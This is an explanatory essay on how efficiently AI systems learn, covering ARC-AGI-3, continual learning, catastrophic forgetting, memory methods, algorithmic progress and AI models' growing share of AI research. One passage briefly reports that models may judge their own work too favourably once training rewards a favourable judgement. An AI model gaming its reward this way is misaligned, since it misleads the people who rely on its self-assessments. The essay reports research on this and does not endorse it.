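François Chollet, an AI researcher, made learning efficiency the definition of intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Without his technical weightings, the idea for a single task is roughly:

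intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's formula includes skill, but developers can increase skill by programming in knowledge or supplying more practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained on about 40 million games against itself, so its strength is weak evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it. A beginner who plays sensibly after twenty games provides stronger evidence. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a strong chess program. The definition also has the problem discussed in the previous pages, because the formula's denominator adds prior knowledge to experience and nobody has a satisfactory common unit for the two.

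A test can avoid the problem by using tasks that are new to everyone. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released such a test, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. A system's score is not the percentage of games it solves. It depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so a system that finishes a game by trying nearly everything can still score badly.

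Even when a game is "new to everyone", people bring prior knowledge to it, just as a language model brings what it learned in training. The LessWrong post describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects, ladders and hazards in a simple platform game. People finished the original in under two minutes but took over 20 when the main visual cues were hidden. They had never played the game before, but in the original they could use their knowledge that ladders are for climbing and spikes should be avoided.

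According to the foundation, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% around the time of release. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on the state of the game, carries out the action the model chooses and controls how much of the earlier play stays available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% from its Standard harness to compare companies' models, because that harness is the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays available to the model during a long session. A player who forgets what a lever did has to use another action to pull it again, so better record-keeping plausibly accounts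 for much of the difference.

The lower figure is the right one for ranking models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools might get. Both came out on the same day, so the difference between them should not be reported as progress. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The higher score is remarkable because a system of a kind that needs vastly more text than a child learned unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people take. But the score counts only actions within the games, so it doesn't show how much the system practiced on similar games during training. Chollet's formula includes that practice in the denominator.

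### When computation can replace experience

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, and describes the view that efficiency within a session is what matters. Efficiency in training and within a session can differ this much because in-context learning builds on what the model learned in training. A trained model can often adopt a notation after seeing it once, much as a child who already knows horses can learn the word "zebra" after seeing one zebra.

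Patel gives the best reason not to worry about the training figure. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be unemployable, but a company can train a model on all of them and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The LessWrong post goes further and argues that models could remain 100 times less efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs, if data, training and use together cost less than the wages they replace.

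Developers can also get more out of the data they have. Training a language model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on an equal amount of new text. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, builds an internal model of a game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. In Private Eye, which demands long exploration, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice and should be counted when comparing machines with people. He's right about the comparison, but an engineer with plenty of computers and little data can reasonably ignore the objection.

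Enlarging the model would not be enough to close the 270,000-fold gap. In the scaling law with both exponents at 0.34, when a training run makes the best use of its computation, half of the avoidable loss comes from the model's limited size and half from limited data. An infinitely large model would remove the first half, so the loss from limited data could double without raising the total. Training would then need about 1/7.7 as much data. Patel gets a saving of about ten times from slightly different constants. Either saving is very small compared with the gap, although the formula comes from finite models and may not hold for an infinitely large one.

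Computation replaces experience only where a system can easily repeat its practice. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task at once and restart from the same point, but they can't all run for the same Senate seat, and a candidate may wait months to learn whether the campaign worked. Patel thinks the need for repeatable practice has already slowed progress at operating ordinary websites, where a shop will block a thousand automated customers. Models can practise on copies of the websites instead, but nobody can build a copy of an electorate. In fields like politics, a model must either learn from few attempts or apply enough of what it learned in training, and whether it can do so is an open question. Success at small games without instructions makes it somewhat more likely, but a campaign lasts far longer and can't be restarted.

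Suppose an insurer invents a new set of codes for water damage and wants to know whether its clerks or an AI model will learn them faster. The comparison should cover only learning the codes, so it should leave out the trillions of tokens the model needed to learn to read, as well as the experience the clerks needed to do the same. The insurer can give both the same two-page guide, then show them claims one at a time, revealing the correct code after each answer. It should start counting from the guide, so that anyone who learns a lot from it gets the credit that Skycak's first student didn't get. It should test several clerks and several fresh sessions of the model, with the claims in different orders, in case one run is lucky.

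If the model typically needs eight claims to become reliable and the clerks need twelve, the model has learned these codes more efficiently, however much training it needed beforehand. The insurer should test both again the following Monday. The clerks will have forgotten some of the codes by then, but the model, in a new session without saved notes, will have to start again from the guide.

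## Whether a system keeps learning after training

A clerk who has handled the insurer's claims for a few months knows which builders tend to exaggerate, while a model with fixed weights and no notes retains nothing from the claims it has handled, even after a thousand of them. Many people who doubt that AGI is near consider this the most important difference between AI and a human worker.

A deployed system keeps learning after training if doing its work makes it better at that work and the improvement lasts. A better model released the next year doesn't count, since that improvement comes from another training run.

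### The saxophone argument

The best-known statement of the problem is the June 2025 essay in which Patel imagined the saxophone pupil. His argument has four premises:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. This kind of improvement needs one learner who keeps what each attempt taught.
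3. Users cannot teach a model this way. They can only write better instructions for a fresh session to read, as if each pupil went home after one mistake and the next had to play Charlie Parker from the teacher's notes.
4. Notes leave out too much of what practice teaches. Reinforcement learning is a poor substitute, because somebody has to construct exercises and rewards for every small part of the job.

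Patel concluded that models would do many separate tasks but could not take over an employee's whole job. He thought that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for instance, an AI video editor would know his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would. He expected a flawed early version well before 2032. He also expected a large jump in the value of AI once it could learn this way, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

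The first premise is too strong as a general claim. A locum doctor is useful on her first morning in a hospital, before she has learned anything about it. The saxophone example also makes the fourth premise look stronger than it is, because the pupil is a beginner. A trained model is more like an accomplished player who has never worked with this band but can do a lot with a page of notes. How much notes can convey depends on the job. Patel allows that they work better in software engineering, which consists largely of text. Even there, he has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of the earlier work left out the reason for it.

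### Two replies

In a reply published below the essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of it but rejects the claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from what people do. He guesses that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and learn less from each correction. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also suspects that some simple further training would have solved Patel's podcasting problems, and that no company had yet made such training easy for customers to use.

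Even a difference of degree can determine whether a system learns fast enough to be useful. An editor who gets three useful comments a day gets about 700 in a working year. A method that needs 100 comments to change a habit could change seven habits that year, while one that needs 10,000 would take 14 years to change one. Greenblatt's reply shows that a new principle may not be necessary, but Patel's forecast depends on how quickly systems improve at learning from less feedback.

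Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, sees a 50% chance that AI systems will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expects them to surpass the best human programmers around the start of that year and then speed up AI research, so that an idea that would otherwise have arrived in 2032 arrives within months. In the scenario, developers reach this kind of learning gradually, by giving systems extra training on recent work every week and later every day.

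Kokotajlo assumes that systems can automate research without learning on the job, whereas Patel's first premise implies that such systems would make poor researchers. Greenblatt sides with Kokotajlo and expects AI research to be fully automated before any system learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Researchers can study the question experimentally. For example, the 2026 paper *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* gives an agent a series of machine-learning projects and measures how earlier projects affect where the agent starts on later ones, what it tries and how well it ends up doing.

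### Why new training damages old learning

The obvious way to make a model learn while in use is to keep adjusting its weights. The first obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which caused Constantinescu's language models to lose nearly all of their first language.

A toy model with two weights shows how training on new data can undo earlier learning. The model predicts the price of sending a parcel by adding *u*, which applies to every parcel, and *v*, which applies only to parcels going abroad. The true prices are £20 abroad and £4 at home, so *u* = 4 and *v* = 16 would get both right. Both weights start at 0, and the training program first uses only foreign parcels. It corrects *u* and *v* equally, so both reach 10 and the model correctly predicts £20. The program then switches to domestic parcels, which involve only *u*, and lowers *u* to 4. Domestic prices are now right, but the predicted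 price of a foreign parcel has dropped to £14.

No parcel in the second stage went abroad, so the loss did not penalise the change. If the program keeps alternating between the two kinds of parcel, the error left on foreign ones halves with every round, from £6 to £3 to £1.50, and the weights approach 4 and 16. The model was always able to fit both tasks, and it forgot the first because it then trained on the second alone.

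Developers can use the same remedy for a language model by mixing old material into the new, but they must then keep the old data and pay to train on it again. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as for a network that can only add up weighted inputs. Guessing gives 50%, so the network had lost nearly a third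 of its advantage over chance. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because the network was tested on each task just after training on it.

The decline appeared with many network designs and training methods. A penalty on large weights reduced it substantially, particularly when combined with small random changes to the weights, a combination close to Ash and Adams's remedy for a bad head start. Dohare's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the less-used units after each example, and the network then seemed able to go on learning indefinitely. The results show that solving forgetting would not be enough to keep a network learning, but because they come from image networks, they do not show how much plasticity a language model would lose.

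### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People forget too, but learning to drive doesn't make them forget French. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained this with two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores a new event at once, in a group of cells that overlaps little with the groups for other events. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common. The brain replays recent events, partly during sleep, and mixes them with older material, so the neocortex can learn from them gradually without overwriting what it already knows.

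Damage to the hippocampus can prevent people from forming new memories while sparing old ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to patients with this condition, because the text a model processes after training does not change its weights.

The comparison works for facts and events but fails for skills. Henry Molaison, the best-known of these patients, got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before. A model with saved notes is in the opposite position, because it has a record of the lesson but hasn't improved through practice. The brain also divides the work less neatly than the theory suggests, and Behrouz and colleagues themselves cite newer research suggesting that memory is spread over many regions. Still, the theory describes a way for quickly stored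 memories to produce lasting change, which a model with frozen weights lacks.

### What developers use instead

A provider can leave the weights unchanged and keep the whole history in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is about 5.6 million every six months, so the words a new employee hears or reads in the first six months would fill fewer than three such contexts. Optimists therefore ask why a model couldn't keep all six months in its context.

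A long context preserves exact wording, including details that nobody recognised as important at the time, but it takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes per token, so 2 million tokens would take up 640 gigabytes for a single user, although newer designs need less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may also perform worse on long texts if it trained on shorter ones. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that people learn by compressing what they experience rather than storing all of it, and he thinks the compression helps them generalise.

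Saving written notes for the model to look up later takes far fewer resources. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on himself because he cannot form new memories. Notes last indefinitely, and people can read and correct them, but anything the writer leaves out is lost, as Patel found with Claude Code.

Notes can also interfere with one another, much as training tasks do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that repaired computer code and saved instructions for themselves. An instruction saved from one type of repair could make the agent worse at another. Filing the instructions by type and retrieving only those for the current type raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further pairs of runs with the tasks in random order, agents with filed notes scored 0.063 higher than agents with a single shared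 collection and 0.055 higher than agents that never saved anything new, so the shared collection was slightly worse than saving no new notes.

More elaborate memory does not always help either. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models. Every form of memory was better than none, but adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

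The third substitute is to periodically train the model on its recent work. To limit forgetting, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. Transformer likens these to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a recipe but will not turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Repeated training can capture habits that nobody could write down, but it needs many more examples than a colleague would. Somebody also has to choose which examples the model should imitate, because a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from users who wanted to corrupt it. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes offering continual learning to customers as a service. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, 2026) examines which lessons need new weights and which can stay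 in notes.

Other researchers want to change the network itself. Google's 2024 Titans design adds a small memory module that adjusts its own weights when its input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues, points out that an ordinary language model has only two speeds of updating, since the part that relates tokens to one another adapts with every token and the layers that hold stored knowledge never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between. One block of weights might update every few hundred tokens, another every few thousand, and a third less often still. Fast blocks pick up new material but soon overwrite it, while slow blocks change little and keep what they have. Because the blocks are connected, knowledge lost from a fast block can partly come back from a slower one.

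This resembles the theory of two memory systems, but with a range of speeds instead of two. The team reports promising results on learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and sorting items into a growing number of categories. These tests are much shorter than six months in a job. A product built this way would also raise a practical problem, because the developer would have to either store separate weights for each customer or share weights changed by one customer's work with everyone else.

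### Measuring improvement on the job

The cleanest way to test whether a system keeps learning after training is to compare how it performs on a task using its accumulated experience with how the same system performs on that task starting afresh. A rising score is poor evidence of learning because the later tasks may have been easier, and a high score is also poor evidence because a strong model may have needed no practice.

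*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of tasks based on this principle. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with at most 15 trial queries per question. The table names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other sequences involve a codebase, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

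The main measure is normalised gain:

gain = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_max − *R*₀)

where *R* is the average reward with experience, *R*₀ is the same system's average when it starts every task afresh, and *R*_max is the highest possible average. A system that gets 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. That is about what the best system achieved. The table compares ways of remembering for the three models tested with more than one:

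| Model | Whole history in context | Notes kept by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically, ACE maintains a playbook, and Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than using systems built to manage memory. Most of their comparisons support this, but Mem0 did as well as the plain history on GPT-5.4, and the notes scored slightly higher on Gemini, within the margin of error. The sequences also contain only tens of tasks, so keeping the full history is easier than it would be after a year at work. None of the systems updated its weights, and all the models date from before the summer of 2026, so the scores don't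 show the limit of what AI can do.

The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, the codebase or the disease studies. Systems often held on to a wrong early conclusion even after feedback contradicted it. The researchers measured the gain on the first task after a change separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. The first shows what carried over, and the second shows how fast the system adapted. Sonnet's notes carried over best, while Claude Code and the systems using plain histories adapted better. GPT-5.4 with its whole history carried over almost nothing.

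The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula, because memory cannot help with tasks that have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ordinary task sequences with sequences constructed so that the solution to an earlier task forms part of a later one. On the ordinary sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse, and good memory designs were hard to tell from bad ones. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which has five sequences of 100 related tasks, agents generally did better when they worked through a sequence than when they did each task separately, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

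Recall alone doesn't show that an agent keeps learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may store a fact perfectly, retrieve it and still ignore or misapply it. To count as continual learning, an improvement should also last after a delay and other work, be replaced when circumstances change, and help with cases the agent hasn't seen.

### Who expects a solution, and when

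By June 2026 Patel had moved from describing the gap to arguing that learning must get back into the weights. He estimates that 30 to 50% of AI companies' computing power goes into running models for users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares the situation to having a brilliant graduate student and never allowing them to take an internship.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that human experts do the learning for them, by collecting data and designing each stage of training. This is right about the weights, but it leaves out the gains Asawa and colleagues measured within a session. *Why AI systems don't learn* proposes, as a roadmap, a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, and a System M that decides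 when to use each. Similarly, a toddler with a new toy may watch another child or start pressing buttons. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that System M would itself develop over millions of simulated lifetimes.

Richard Sutton thinks the term "continual learning" is a symptom of the problem, because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab together, argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating. According to the overview of their October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare's experiment is weaker evidence, because it showed that resetting less-used units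 preserves the ability to learn new tasks, not that it prevents forgetting old ones. Resetting could erase useful knowledge, since a unit that matters only for the annual tax return might look unused for most of the year.

A more general argument is that a system trained only to imitate can never become a continual learner. A language model learns to continue a text as its writer would. To correctly write an entry in a beginner's practice diary from five years later, it would have to work out how five years of practice had changed her playing, and the only known way to do that is to run a process like the practice itself. By this argument, a model can reproduce what people do at each level of skill without containing the process that took them from one level to the next.

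In-context learning is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because models acquired it by predicting text. The argument also applies only to models with fixed weights. A developer can add reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt suggests that an AI could run a training loop on its own work. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that imitation and a longer context will be enough, but it doesn't rule out a larger system that includes a language model.

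Others expect that no special solution will be needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Douglas's forecast has the earliest deadline, the end of this year. Tests published so far in 2026 do not support it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents. However, "satisfying" is a vague standard, and a company could have an unreleased method. Kokotajlo's date is two years later than Douglas's and Patel's is six years later, so it is too early to judge either forecast. Amodei gave no date.

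### An assistant's first year in the accounts office

The manager who expected an assistant to know his firm's accounts by December can now test this. Suppose the assistant keeps notes, and it coded 60% of invoices correctly in January and 85% in December. He runs it on 200 December invoices several times with its notes and several times without them. It averages 85% with the notes and 80% without. Experience in the job has therefore added five percentage points, a normalised gain of 5/20, or 25%.

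If the provider still offers the January model, he can also run it on the same invoices without notes. A score of 62% would mean that two points of the year's 25-point improvement came from easier invoices, 18 from the provider's newer model, and five from the assistant's notes. An apprentice would have gained most of the 25 points through practice.

He should also check where the five points come from. If they all come from suppliers who appear in the notes, the assistant has remembered individual cases, and its notes won't help with a new supplier that has similar habits. The hardest test comes when a familiar supplier changes its invoices, for instance by moving delivery charges to a separate line. If the assistant then does worse with its notes than without them, it is still applying the old rule, and someone will have to find and correct the note that contains it.

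## How improvements carry over from one AI model to the next

In the accounts office, 18 points of the year's 25-point gain came from the provider's newer model. People often describe such a gain as the assistant growing up, as if the December model were the January model after more schooling. Whether that description is accurate depends on what each new model inherited from the previous one and what it had to relearn from scratch.

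### What a new model takes over

Few developers publish enough to fill in such a list, but the Allen Institute for AI does. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code, and copies of the weights from different points in training.

| What can carry over | How it reaches the new model | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers continue training from the old ones | Not from Olmo 2, but the chat and reasoning versions continue from Olmo 3's own pretrained weights |
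| Text written by older models | Developers add it to the training data | Part of the mathematics and code in later training |
| A stronger model's answers | The new model learns to imitate them | Worked solutions from Chinese reasoning models |
| Code | Developers reuse and edit it | Much of the network design and training software |
| Know-how | Researchers remember what worked and what failed | Choices of data, model size and training settings |

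Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Both began pretraining with random weights and went through nearly 6 trillion tokens, relearning the grammar and arithmetic that Olmo 2 had already learned. Pupils don't have to start over like this each school year. Developers have reasons to start again. Old weights may not fit a network of a different shape, and Ash and Adams found that a network trained from old weights can perform worse than one trained from random weights.

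Learning from a stronger model's answers is called distillation. A training text shows only that "mat" came after "the cat sat on the". An older model can also supply probabilities for other words, such as 0.2 for "roof" and almost zero for "theorem", so the new model gets more information from the same sentence. Olmo 3's developers used a simpler form of distillation, training it on solutions written by other models. Some of its reasoning skill therefore comes from models outside its own family, which makes the comparison to a single learner growing up even less accurate.

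Know-how probably matters more than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce the weights of any public product. Estimates for the Olmo 3 family are similar. Most of those experiments left behind only what researchers learned from them.

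The NanoGPT speedrun separates the two kinds of progress completely. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can, starting from the previous record-holder's code but with fresh weights. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, or about 4.4% faster per improvement on average. Every run stops at the same loss, so the last model is no better than the first, and all the progress is in the code and in what the contestants have learned.

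A series of models is therefore more like a school that keeps improving its teaching and takes in a new pupil each year. The new pupil usually does better, but may be unable to do something that last year's pupil could. A firm that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model should test them again on the next, even if the provider reports higher average scores. It should also ask whether the new model was trained from the old one's weights, because it can't tell this from the version number.

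### A few large steps or many small ones

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, describes progress as piecemeal in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web, they had to improve models one area at a time. To improve a model's command of a niche in finance, they find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng nevertheless expects this laborious work to keep producing rapid progress.

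To measure the size of the steps, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. If that computation falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that took 900 units takes 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated roughly this rate for pretraining from 2012 to 2023, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over the period.

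In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a new estimate. They first combined 38 tests into one scale of capability, and then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it, *k* is the gain from more computation and *b* is the quality of the methods, including the data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

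The range is 1 to 50, mostly because the three families of Meta models gave different values of *k*. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They left out distilled models because computation used for the teacher model would otherwise look like an improvement in the student model's methods.

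The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organisation, published a much higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes one level of capability at a time and fits a line through the models that each set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. At the median level, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year, and an average across levels with subjective weights gave about 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

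The MIRI estimates measure the resources a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. They are useful for judging how soon a small company could match today's leader, but not how fast the leader is improving, because a latecomer can copy methods or learn from the leader's answers. Readers of the post also objected that newer models may be better prepared for the tests themselves.

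These rates don't show whether the gains came in large or small steps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer techniques from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most techniques had cut the computation needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold reduction, but the techniques together achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction because their benefits overlapped.

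The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory, with the transformer. This gain grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, worked out in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else the team counted contributes a factor of only about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

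These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The team tested no improvements in data and stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

Data may well explain much of what is missing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with a network recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives a factor of 44, but the yearly rate they report for both together implies only about 15, so here too the gains overlap. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that many changes to the network were valuable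 because they made large training runs possible.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move some estimates of the speed of progress by nearly a factor of ten. There is better evidence about how progress happened than about how fast. The design of the network seems to have improved through a few large changes, while data and particular skills improved through many small ones. A person who has always learned in small steps will probably continue to, but a field with this history could get another change as large as the transformer, or go years without one.

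### How a field gets stuck

Chess players who know one solution can miss a better one, and a research field may do something similar. Economists call this lock-in. In 1985 Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY stayed in use after the mechanical reasons for it had gone.

W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide which of two competing designs wins. Suppose each design suits half of the users. A user gets 10 points of benefit from the design that suits her and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one she chooses. If one design happens to get more than 20 users ahead, its lead adds more than the 2 points a user loses by choosing the design that suits her less. From then on, everyone chooses the leading design, so nobody finds out whether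 the other would have improved more with use.

Sara Hooker applied the idea to AI in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost for decades because, although researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, the computers of the time did the necessary calculations slowly. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to do them well. Today's chips and software are built around large neural networks, so a method that needs a different kind of calculation starts at a disadvantage.

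Lock-in differs from a habit because people can be aware of it and still have good reason not to change. Unlike the chess players, who did not realise what was holding them back, a researcher may know that another approach deserves a try and still sensibly choose the standard one, because the chips, the code and her colleagues' experience all favour it. Telling her to think more flexibly won't help much. But training a new model starts from fresh weights, with no old habits to undo, so a field can switch quickly once the advantage is clear, as language researchers did when they moved from LSTMs to transformers within a few years.

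Showing that history influenced a field's choices doesn't prove that the field is on a poor path. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to David's example of the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, typists have lost little by keeping it. Slow progress isn't proof either, because the problem may be hard.

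Good evidence would be a rival method that outperforms the standard one after researchers have given both equal care and suitable software, but that developers still avoid because of the cost of switching. Equal care is hard to arrange. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, so their comparison may be somewhat unfair to LSTMs, which did worse. Researchers also long believed that one simple training method was much worse for transformers than the usual one, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

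The comparison also has to cover models of several sizes, because a method's advantage may appear only at a large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A research group with little computing power could therefore have the better method and be unable to demonstrate it.

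Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because computing power kept growing and they looked for ways to use it. If so, a halt in that growth might lead them to methods they have neglected. Nobody has yet shown that AI research is stuck, but researchers have made few of the comparisons needed to tell.

### When models help to build their successors

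AI models now do a growing share of the work of building new models, whereas pupils have no part in designing the brains of next year's pupils. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's Claude models led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic made the measurement itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

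Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure.

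Asking staff how much faster they work is not a reliable substitute. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

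Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

research return × effect of capability on research × effect of better methods on capability > 1

For the first, they assume that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. Making methods 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, those 0.065 points would raise effort by 1%, which would make methods another 1% more efficient. If each point raised effort by more than that, each round of improvement would be larger than the one before.

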